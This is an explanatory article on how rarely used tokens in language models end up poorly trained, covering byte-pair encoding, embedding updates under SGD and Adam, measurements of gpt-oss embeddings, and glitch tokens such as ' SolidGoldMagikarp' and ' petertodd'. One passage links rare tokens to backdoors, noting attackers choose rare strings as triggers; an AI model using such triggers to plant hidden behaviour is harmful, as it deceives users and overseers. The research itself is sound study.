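# How rarely used tokens become carriers of unintended learned content

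## What are tokens and embeddings, and why are some tokens rarely used?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, fragment or symbol that the model handles as one unit with its own number. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Most tokens in the vocabulary appear constantly in ordinary text, but some, called rare tokens, hardly ever appear in the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training. Some of these rare tokens make models misbehave.

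The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. It is a Reddit username that has its own entry, number 43,453, in the 50,257-token vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it returned the word "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", another username, it returned "182". Copying a string is among the easiest tasks for a language model, so explaining these failures starts with how a username became a token.

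### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use some version of byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from the 1990s. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges. Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and otherwise work the same way.

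Sennrich and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word. Ten merges give this:

| Merge | Pair | Count when merged | New symbol | Separate uses after all ten merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 0 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 0 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 3 |
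| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 0 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 2 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | 0 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | 0 |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· | 5 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | 3 |

Half of the new symbols are no longer used. The procedure created "es" because it was the most frequent pair in the text, but the next merge absorbed every "es" into "est". The entry for "es" remains in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that their tokenizer had learned "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard", after which "safeguar" never appeared as a separate token in the training text. They left infrequent units out of their translation model's vocabulary, but developers of later language models have mostly kept them.

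Byte-pair encoding creates tokens based on repetition alone, whatever its source. Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, traces several odd tokens to the most prolific posters on r/counting, a Reddit forum where members post ever larger whole numbers. One of them, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, and " davidjl" is token 23,282. Repetition in a single file can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer data is public, to one document with examples of very long Java variable names. They traced others to one Wordle program with a word list sorted by Swiss German dialect.

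### Embedding rows and output rows

The model receives a token's number, not its letters, and uses that number to look up a row in a table. This row, called an embedding, is a list of learned numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The rows hold arbitrary values before training, so whatever the model's weights encode about the meaning or spelling of token 43,453 comes from the texts in which that token appeared.

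A second table works at the other end. Once the model has processed a text, it has a list of numbers, h, that summarizes what should come next. Each token i has an output row uᵢ of the same length, and the model scores the token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score(i) = h · uᵢ

It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

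The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so every token takes part in every prediction, including tokens that are never the right answer.

A language model's input and output embedding tables are large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, with 2,880 numbers for each token, or about 579 million numbers per table. The card gives 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output tables together, which is twice the size of one table, so the two are separate.

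Other models use one table for both jobs. Press and Wolf's *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended this arrangement, known as tied embeddings, and found that it improved prediction. It also saves parameters, which matters most in small models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie their embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that do not. In the configurations of Alibaba's Qwen family listed in *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

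Tying affects what a row represents. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied models with similar untied ones and found that the shared table resembles an output table more than an input table. Corrections from the output side dominate early in training, and scaling up the corrections from the input side reduced the bias. Press and Wolf had seen the same resemblance in much smaller networks ten years earlier. For a rare token in a tied model, this suggests that the numbers representing it at the input are largely a by-product of the model learning to almost never predict it.

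### Why some tokens end up rare

Developers normally build the tokenizer first, on a smaller collection of text, and then train the model on a different and often cleaner one. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed this as a partial explanation for the odd tokens they found, many of which looked like fragments of online shops, game logs and Reddit threads that a careful curator would have removed before training.

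Whether a token is rare depends on both the tokenizer and the model's training data, so the same token can be harmless in one model and broken in another. Comparisons across models support this. Land and Bartolo picked out the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, prompted the model to repeat each candidate, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of even 1%. In GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, 10 of 993 candidates were confirmed. OLMo v1.7, which used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but trained on other text, had 178 confirmed tokens. GPT-2 had 49 or 67, depending on the size of the model, while two later models that reused its tokenizer, Phi-2 and GPT-J, had 103 and 200. The GPT-2 comparison is less exact because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to choose its candidates by a different measure.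 Still, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

Leftover fragments are a more common source. GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan", just as the toy vocabulary has "es" as well as "est". Sun and colleagues measured how many such leftovers there are. For each token they took F₁, the number of times it stands alone in a large sample of English web text, and F₂, the number of times it disappears into a longer token, and computed

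R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

A low R can also belong to a useful word such as "perform", which often sits inside "performance". So they added a test of the token's neighbours, because a true leftover such as " includ" or " tremend" has only a handful of possible continuations. Tokens that meet both criteria make up 5.1% of the English tokens in the Qwen vocabulary, 8.0% in OpenAI's o200k, 8.1% in Llama-3 and 10.4% in Gemma-3. The general size of these figures is more reliable than their ranking, since the cut-offs for Qwen differ from those for the other three and the web sample is only a proxy for the models' real training data. Leftovers appear mostly when something splits a word in an unusual place. If "assembly" is misspelled with a third s, for example, the tokenizer may produce "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is rare in the training data.

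Developers leave other vocabulary entries unused on purpose. GPT-J has 143 dummy tokens that only round its vocabulary up to 50,400, a size that divides more conveniently. Developers also reserve tokens so that they or their users can give them a role later without changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo count 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba's vocabulary of 65,536. Some reserved tokens that should have been untrained, such as the one for masking out a word, showed signs of training, probably because programming guides mention them in plain text and the tokenizer converted those mentions into the actual tokens.

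Spam is another source of rarely used tokens. OpenAI introduced the o200k vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024 and was still using it for GPT-5 in August 2025. Soon after its release, people who looked through the list found that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, according to a reporter quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label every o200k token of more than two Chinese characters. The panel marked 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 gambling phrases (such as "everyday lottery") and 219 from pornography. To check other developers' vocabularies, the researchers trained a language model on the panel's labels and gave it web search results for each token. It flagged 48 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary and 17 in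 DeepSeek-V3's. The share for o200k is somewhat uncertain, since another published version of the count puts gambling and pornography together at only a little over 23%.

Spam pages repeat the same long phrase word for word, so byte-pair encoding keeps merging its pieces until the whole phrase is one token. Many of the longest tokens can therefore be spam phrases even if most of the training data is not spam. Language Log misreads the reporter's figure, a share of the longest tokens, as meaning that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that pages related to one prominent example, the name of a pornographic actress, made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

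OpenAI has not published its data, so it is less certain what happened to these phrases after the company built the tokenizer. If the company filtered them out before training the model, they are another case of mismatch. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from the later, more selective stages of training, and that the models became worse at handling them as a result. Their evidence is indirect. They found one gambling phrase 67 times on a news page from a public web dataset, packed around an otherwise normal article.

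### What training can attach to a rare token

Rare tokens matter mainly because developers and users often fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset. In fine-tuning, an identifier is a token or short string that names one new subject, such as a particular person or dog that an image model is learning to depict. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger.

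The person with a dog and the attacker with a backdoor have very different goals, but both train a model to associate a string with new material, and both have reason to choose a string with few existing associations. The trainer has a particular association in mind, but the training examples usually have other things in common, and the model may learn to associate those with the token too.

Discussions of the question tend to call a token "rare" when they could mean any of three properties.

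*Rarity in pretraining* means how few times the token occurred in the original data. Outsiders usually can't count this because they don't have the data. OLMo's developers do share theirs, and Land and Bartolo found that in OLMo, measures computed from a token's rows closely match its true frequency, from tokens the model never saw to the most common ones.

Whether a token is *poorly learned* depends on the model's weights and shows in its behaviour. Poor learning usually accompanies rarity, but not always. In the Llama-3 vocabulary, Sun and colleagues identify 7,966 English leftovers, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens, in any language, that the 8-billion-parameter model fails to repeat. Most leftovers are therefore rarer than the longer tokens that absorbed them but still common enough to be learned adequately. The lottery phrases may be the opposite case, frequent in pretraining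 but poorly learned. A token can also be well learned only as an input or only as an output. Jamba's training clearly included its start-of-text marker, but the model gives the marker a probability of about one in a hundred million as an output, because it only ever occurs at the beginning of an input.

*Exclusivity* depends only on the fine-tuning data. If the word "harbour" appears in the caption of every picture of one dog and in no other caption, it is exclusive to that dog, even if the pretraining data included many harbours. A token that never appeared in pretraining would not be exclusive if the trainer spread it across all the captions.

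These three properties tend to occur together. A string that people rarely write is likely to be poorly learned and unlikely to appear by chance in the rest of the fine-tuning data. This makes it convenient for training a model to associate a behaviour with the string, but if the training succeeds, any of the three properties could be responsible. To start to separate their effects, researchers need a comparison with a common word that is used just as exclusively for that behaviour.

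## What does training do to a token it almost never sees?

Whether a rare token ends up poorly learned depends on how training updates its rows. At each position in a training text, the model predicts the next token, and its loss is −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability it gave to t, the token that actually comes next. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from each weight.

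### Updates to the input row and the output row

The model looks up only the input rows of the tokens in the text. The other input rows don't affect the loss, so their gradient is exactly zero. When a token appears, its row receives a gradient from the prediction at that position and from any later predictions that depend on it. Training therefore updates the input rows of rare words only a few times, as *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* pointed out.

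Output rows are different because the model scores every token at every position. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient for the output row of token i:

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Here yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. SGD therefore changes the row by −ηpᵢh when the token is incorrect, lowering its score in similar contexts, and by +η(1 − pᵢ)h when it is correct, raising its score.

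At the start of training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000. When a token is the right answer, training pushes its row up about 50,000 times as hard as it pushes the row down when the token is not the right answer. Over a long run, the upward and downward pushes balance when the model's average probability for the token equals the token's frequency in the data. A token that never occurs gets no upward pushes, so its probability keeps falling. Under SGD the fall slows, because each downward push is proportional to the token's current probability.

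These pushes also share a direction. The parts of h that vary between texts mostly cancel over many steps, but the average h is not zero, so all the unused output rows drift away from that average together. Land and Bartolo interpret the shared direction as a learned constant that lets the model give strongly negative scores to tokens that are never correct, and they use it to search for under-trained tokens. So the output row of an unused token reflects something learned, that the model should not predict it, but the input row does not.

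### Weight decay and tied embeddings

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its usual "decoupled" form, the shrinkage is separate from the gradient update and multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the decay setting. An input row that gets no gradient keeps this fraction of its length after T steps:

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT)

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay setting of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3 and the row keeps about 5% of its length. Learning rates usually fall during training, which weakens the decay. If the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.0003 to zero, its average is half the peak and the row keeps about 22%. Decay shortens the row without turning it, so the row still points in its initial random direction. Some developers exempt embeddings from decay, in which case an untouched row stays at its starting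 value.

In a tied model, each token's row receives both input-side and output-side updates. Every row changes at every step, and unless its token is in the input, the change comes entirely from the output side. The embedding of an unused token therefore moves along with those of all the other unused tokens and becomes more like them, rather than staying where it started or fading to zero.

| Row of a token that never occurs | Gradient | Result |
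|---|---|---|
| Separate input row, with decay | None | Shrinks towards zero in its original random direction |
| Separate input row, no decay | None | Stays at its starting value |
| Separate output row | pᵢh at every position | Moves away from the average h with the other unused rows |
| Shared row in a tied model | pᵢh at every position | Moves like an output row, but also serves as the input |

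### When a rare token reappears

Few developers train language models with plain SGD. Most use some version of Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, presented as well suited to sparse gradients, meaning gradients that are usually zero. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by −ηm / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A correction for the first steps of training has no effect later. A weight with a steady gradient g has m = g and √v = |g|, so it moves by η per step.

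Suppose a token has been absent for many thousands of steps, so that both averages for its input row have faded almost to zero. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, its next appearance gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². The size of the step is

η × 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2η

Unless the gradient is so small that ε matters, its size cancels out, and a weak gradient moves each number in the row by 3.2 learning rates, just as a strong one does.

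The row also keeps changing after the token stops appearing. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that Adam continues to apply updates between nonzero gradients, although it has no new information. In this example, each step is about 0.9 times the previous one, and the steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is roughly 0.01 for each number in the row, or half of a typical starting value of 0.02. A single appearance can therefore change an untrained row considerably, and after a handful of appearances the row's content will depend heavily on what those texts happened to be about.

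The size of the effect depends on the settings. With β₂ = 0.95, another common choice, the first step is 0.45 learning rates and the total is about 6. The calculation also assumes "dense" updates, in which Adam updates every row of the table at every step. Some implementations skip the rows of absent tokens, so those tokens' running averages don't decay.

If the token comes back sooner, the previous gradient is still in v and makes the next step smaller. In *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, Kim (2026) proves for a simple one-dimensional problem that this memory can slow training considerably when the time between rare large gradients is close to the time v takes to decay. The result is not about tokens, but the input row of a token that appears occasionally gets a similar pattern of gradients.

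### How Adam treats rare tokens as outputs

Training pushes a rare token's output row down slightly at each step where the token isn't the right answer, and up sharply when it is. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam upsets the balance between these pushes. When the token is the right answer, the large gradient immediately raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, so Adam divides the upward step by a large number. Then v decays until the token's next appearance, and Adam divides the downward steps by smaller and smaller numbers. As a result, the token's probability settles below its true frequency.

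Kar solves a simplified case exactly. It has a single adjustable score, a token that arrives at regular intervals, and an optimizer that works like Adam without the average m. The result depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where q is the token's frequency and B is the number of predictions in a batch. This is the gap between appearances, measured against the memory of v. For rare tokens, the ratio of the model's probability to the true frequency approaches

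κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1))

which is 77% at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5 and 3% at κ = 10. The learning rate makes no difference to where the probability settles.

In large-scale pretraining, few tokens are rare enough for this to matter. With four million predictions per batch and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for a token that occurs less than once in 80 million predictions. Stray usernames and leftover fragments could well be that rare, though ordinary words are not. Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, so the effect can reach far more of the vocabulary.

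Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data with known probabilities. With β₂ = 0.95, Adam gave the rarest tokens probabilities that were about a fifteenth of their true frequency (geometric mean). With β₂ = 0.999, they were only about 6% too low. Half of the model's vocabulary never occurred in the data. SGD left those tokens with a typical probability of about one in 700,000, while Adam with β₂ = 0.95 pushed them down to about one in 800 billion. Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in a large language model, and nobody has yet shown that it is.

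Adam also moves the embedding table as a whole. The output gradients at each step add up to zero across the vocabulary, so SGD leaves the average embedding unchanged. Adam rescales each row separately, so the changes no longer cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam takes relatively larger steps on the rows of rare tokens. They trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on three amounts of data. With standard Adam, the average embedding was 63% to 82% as long as a typical embedding, so the whole table had drifted far off centre. With a modified Adam that uses the same v for every token, the figure was 1% to 3%.

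For a separate output table, the drift is harmless in itself, because adding the same vector to every output row leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In a tied model, the drift also shifts the input embeddings. In the same experiments, changing the optimizer reversed the relation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding. The correlation ranged from −0.47 to −0.66 with standard Adam, so rarer tokens tended to have longer embeddings, and from +0.77 to +0.87 with the modified version.

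### Rare tokens in the rest of the network

Processing a rare token also involves the layers between the two tables, which learn from all tokens. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token typically stays high, drops over a fairly short stretch of training, and then levels off. The drops come at very different times, and some tokens show no drop by the end of training. The researchers report that the timing is consistent with the usual expectations about token frequency. But they measured each occurrence of a token in its own context, so a common word in an unusual sentence can also be learned late.

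In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They found that the models learned frequent tokens faster than rare ones, and that the gap widened with more weight decay. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks every token's row at every step, while only frequent tokens receive enough gradient to offset the shrinkage.

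The usual measure of training progress, average loss, hardly reflects this. When Pinto and colleagues raised the decay setting from 0 to 1, average loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while an average that counts every vocabulary entry equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The effect was small at a setting of 0.1, where the two losses were 0.052 and 0.070. Because the runs were short and the learning rate was low, even a setting of 1 would have shortened an untouched row by only about a fifth. A more serious limitation is that the models had nearly memorized the reviews, with a training accuracy of almost 99%, so these losses are weak evidence about rare tokens in new text.

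In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons (individual units) that specialize in rare tokens, in one of the last layers of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They fixed each neuron in turn at its average value and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. A small group of neurons, 1.7% in one example, affected that loss far more than the rest, and this group emerged gradually during training.

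Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons in the group form a coordinated subnetwork and are active together, but the correlations in their appendix give this little support. The average correlation between neurons was between 0.004 and 0.052 within the rare-token groups, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for randomly chosen neurons. In GPT-2 Large, neurons in the rare-token groups were no more correlated than the randomly chosen ones.

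In a follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) rejects the idea of a separate module for rare tokens. According to this analysis, rare tokens draw on extra neurons, but those neurons are scattered, and attention heads do not preferentially route rare tokens to them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, although some of its numbers suggest clustering. Its clustering score was 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.17 for random ones in Pythia-70M, and 0.27 against 0.18 in GPT-2 XL. It seems fairly safe to say that some neurons matter more for rare tokens than for common ones, but whether they form a distinct group is unsettled.

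A different kind of test suggests that models mostly use the same mechanism for rare and common tokens. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave Pythia models a simple copying task with tokens from four frequency bands. For each band they extracted circuits, meaning small sets of connections that are enough to perform the task. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and looked different, but circuits from one band worked well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect some specialization, since it found a difference in small models that used two separate mechanisms, but it could miss specialization inside a single component.

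None of this work covers the most extreme tokens. Liu and colleagues kept only correctly spelled English words, and the Pythia models have few under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 in the 6.7-billion-parameter version. If the layers that all tokens share also handle a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp", the problem probably starts with the token's embedding row.

### A test on gpt-oss

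Anyone can check this account by measuring the rows in the gpt-oss models, because OpenAI has released the weights and the input and output tables are separate. Tokens that never occurred in training should have input rows that are either close to zero or still at their starting length.

About 936 rows fit this description. Each has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of around 2, far below the others. The row for " code" has a length of 244, and the row for "The" has a length of 233. Nearly all of the 936 rows belong to reserved tokens or to single bytes that rarely appear in text as separate tokens.

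It is harder to say why the 936 rows have a length of about 2. Each row has 2,880 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.037. The rows may have started at that size and never changed. They may also have started with entries of around 1, the default for embedding tables in PyTorch, the software OpenAI used, and then decayed to less than 4% of their original length. Without knowing the starting size, we can't tell from the present length how long the rows decayed, if they did.

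The longest rows outside English include those for Chinese gambling and pornography phrases and for fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus with few speakers. Most of these tokens are probably rare, yet many of their rows have a length of more than 200. Decay alone can't explain this, because if these tokens had never occurred in training, their rows should be about as short as those of the reserved tokens.

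A model can also have a long row for a token it has learned poorly. One of the phrases, which translates roughly as "colour entertainment lottery", has a row of length 208. Five OpenAI models, including both gpt-oss models and GPT-5, had four attempts each, and none could both translate the phrase and name its language.

Adam's behaviour is one possible explanation. With the first settings used above (a learning rate of 0.0003 and β₂ = 0.999), each isolated appearance can move every entry by about 0.01, so about 400 appearances that all pushed in the same direction would produce a row of length 200. With β₂ = 0.95, it would take about 2,100. These figures are only illustrative, since the model card gives no optimizer settings. Spam phrases recur in nearly identical contexts, so their gradients may well point in more consistent directions than those of ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues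 suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining and missing from later stages, which would also fit rows that are long but of little use to the finished model.

Results from other models suggest that row length has no simple relationship to token frequency. In *BPE Gets Picky*, Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024) found two groups of short rows in their translation models, one for rare tokens and one for the most frequent tokens. They suggest that very frequent tokens occur in so many contexts that their representations become unspecific. In gpt-oss, however, the row for "The" is among the longest.

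One reader of the gpt-oss measurements similarly objected that too many influences affect length for it to be conclusive, and recommended ablations, which alter or remove something in the model to see what changes. The reader also noted that explaining the short rows by decay assumes separate tables, which gpt-oss has, and decoupled decay, for which there is only indirect evidence. In an older form of weight decay, the shrinkage is part of the gradient, and Adam rescales it with the rest of the gradient. Each entry in an untouched row would then shrink by up to the full learning rate at each step, and the row would be almost zero within some thousands of steps. The short rows are well above zero, so OpenAI probably did not apply that form to the input table. It could still have used decoupled decay or no decay at all.

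Length is also a poor guide to how strongly a token affects the model. The gpt-oss models rescale their internal values to a standard size before each processing block, so the first block receives a row of length 2 at the same strength as one of length 200. Length matters afterwards, because the model adds the block's output to the original row, not the rescaled one. That output can easily be much larger than a row of length 2, and later blocks may then receive little information about which token it was.

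## How do language models behave when given an under-trained token?

A token is under-trained when it appeared too rarely in a model's training data for the model to learn proper embeddings for it. Many glitch tokens, which make a model fail at simple tasks such as repeating them, are under-trained. Researchers found the first large group of glitch tokens by accident in January 2023.

### The discovery

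Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the embedding rows of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means, which groups nearby points around a centre. Most of the clusters made sense, because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", kept coming up, usually for clusters they did not belong to.

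Many of these tokens lie close to the average of all the rows in the embedding table, though Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest rows. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports that in GPT-J " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average, while a typical token is 1.00 away. Because the table has so many dimensions, the members of a cluster all lie some distance from its centre, and a token near the average of the whole table can be closer to that centre than any member is. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, however, the odd tokens are among the farthest from the average.

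Rumbelow and Watkins then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT cut the list to 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", mostly word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT returned as "sovereignty". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird". When asked to repeat these, davinci-instruct-beta replied that it couldn't hear, insulted the user, spelled out unrelated words, or returned a different word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". About 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the model could easily repeat.

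Some replies also varied between attempts, although Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature (the randomness in choosing each token) to zero. For " guiActiveUn", the model returned "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The researchers guess that the most likely tokens had such similar probabilities that tiny rounding errors changed which one the model chose.

The problem is specific to glitch tokens. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave GPT-J three examples of copying followed by a new string, it copied all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. A nonsense string is split into several familiar tokens, which the model can copy one by one. GPT2-xl, a much smaller model, copied 43 of the 85 glitch tokens.

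Davinci-instruct-beta sometimes produced one glitch token when asked to repeat another. It wrote " Dragonbound" in reply to a Japanese string, but always answered "Deity" when asked to repeat " Dragonbound". The model could therefore output " Dragonbound", so its failure to repeat that token came from processing it as input.

### "Distribute" and "disperse"

Different GPT-3 models had different stock answers to " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, the pseudonymous researchers Janus and JDP (2023) used these differences to work out which models were related. They asked each model to repeat the token, supplied the start of its answer, and recorded the probabilities for what came next. Among these continuations, "dis" leads to "disperse" and "dist" to "distribute".

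| Model | Origin | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned from code-davinci-002 | 99.99% | Almost 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned from code-davinci-002 | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci | Another base model | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The base model was split between the two words, and fine-tuning made each descendant favor one of them almost exclusively. ChatGPT, which has the same base model, also answered "distribute". The method worked less well on other models. It clearly linked one smaller pair, curie and text-curie-001, but for the two smallest pairs the correct base model led the next candidate by a factor of less than three. Two other fine-tuned models matched none of the base models tested.

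Janus tentatively suggests that if pretraining hardly changes a token's row from its random starting values, the row may happen to lie near those for "distribute" and "disperse". Models with the same starting values would then share the quirk. The results fit this explanation, but the related models also shared all of their pretraining, so they could instead have inherited something code-davinci-002 learned about the token from text.

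### What could explain the answers?

The simplest possibility is that the row holds no information about the token, and the model improvises from the rest of the prompt. A later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins's first post took roughly this view, writing that training had mapped the tokens to "more or less random features". Alternatively, the row may hold a faint trace of the few texts in which the token did appear. Or the row may be so similar to those of other tokens that the model confuses them. These explanations make different predictions:

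| Test | No information | Faint trace | Confusion with nearby rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answers with the token's real uses | No connection | Some connection | Connection only by accident |
| Give the token the row of another unused token | Little change | The connection disappears | Answers change with the row's neighbours |
| Retrain on the same data from new starting values | Different answers | Related answers | Different answers, if the neighbours were accidental |

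Some evidence suggests that under-trained tokens retain a trace of the text they came from. ChatGPT returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and, at one point, "406" for " Smartstocks". A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post found both usernames on a single page, along with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and several others. If these people posted on the counting forum, as davidjl123 did, it would make sense to associate their names with numbers. Willison noted that GPT-4's attempts at " davidjl" included "jndl" and "JDL", which share several letters with the original. But "distribute", a response to " SolidGoldMagikarp", has no obvious connection with counting, and ChatGPT had earlier answered "Followers" for " Smartstocks".

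Models may confuse under-trained tokens with one another because their embeddings lie close together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, closely enough that the clusters could be used to find more glitch tokens. In GPT-J, two tokens that are each 0.063 from the average embedding can be at most 0.126 apart, so the model receives nearly the same input for both, although later rescaling may magnify the difference.

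Tracing a particular answer to a particular neighbour is harder. Rumbelow and Watkins found many glitch tokens among the nearest neighbours of " newcom" in the models whose embedding rows they had, but they got similar lists for almost any token they tried, since tokens near the average are close to everything. GPT-3's rows were not public, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the " newcom" behaviour.

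A model's confidence might help explain why it misreads a token. If it has no information about the token, it would probably spread its probability over many answers, whereas if the token's embedding row is very close to that of a familiar word, it could give a confident wrong answer. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) searched GPT-4's vocabulary for tokens that led to low-confidence predictions and found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies, for $24.39 in fees. This method would miss tokens that GPT-4 confidently misreads, so the count can't settle which explanation is more common. Confidence can also come from later training, as the shift from 33% to almost 100% for "dist" shows.

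### The " petertodd" token

The most discussed glitch token is " petertodd", number 37,444, which matches the name of a Bitcoin developer. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) reports that when a request to repeat the token included the word "immediately", davinci-instruct-beta spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" letter by letter. When Watkins asked about the token casually, the same model often answered as if asked about a tyrant, an antagonist or a nihilist. Its poems about " petertodd" were mostly bleak, though a smaller share were cheerful or about cryptocurrency.

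The cryptocurrency poems suggest that the token carried some learned content. Watkins also gave the base model, davinci, a conversation that ended just before naming the subject of a poem. The model usually supplied "him" or "you", but sometimes "king of ethereum", "coinbase" or "XMR", the symbol of a cryptocurrency. Nothing else in the prompt had to do with money. One plausible source is the developer's website, petertodd.org, because the tokenizer turns the first part of that address into this token whenever the address follows a space.

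Text-davinci-003, by contrast, mentioned " petertodd" in only 12 of the 2,000 poems Watkins had it write about the name. Of those poems, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", often as a moon goddess, and hundreds mentioned " Skydragon" or " Pyrrha". These are characters in a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, and garbled files from the game appear in the public part of the text used to build the vocabulary. The game has no evident connection with Bitcoin, but " Leilan" and " Skydragon" are themselves glitch tokens, so confusion between similar rows is the most likely explanation.

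Similarity between input rows can't be the whole explanation, because similarity is symmetric and the substitutions ran in one direction. Watkins saw " petertodd" turn into almost every other glitch token, but never saw another token turn into " petertodd". The asymmetry may come from the output rows, if training had pushed some tokens' scores down further than others'.

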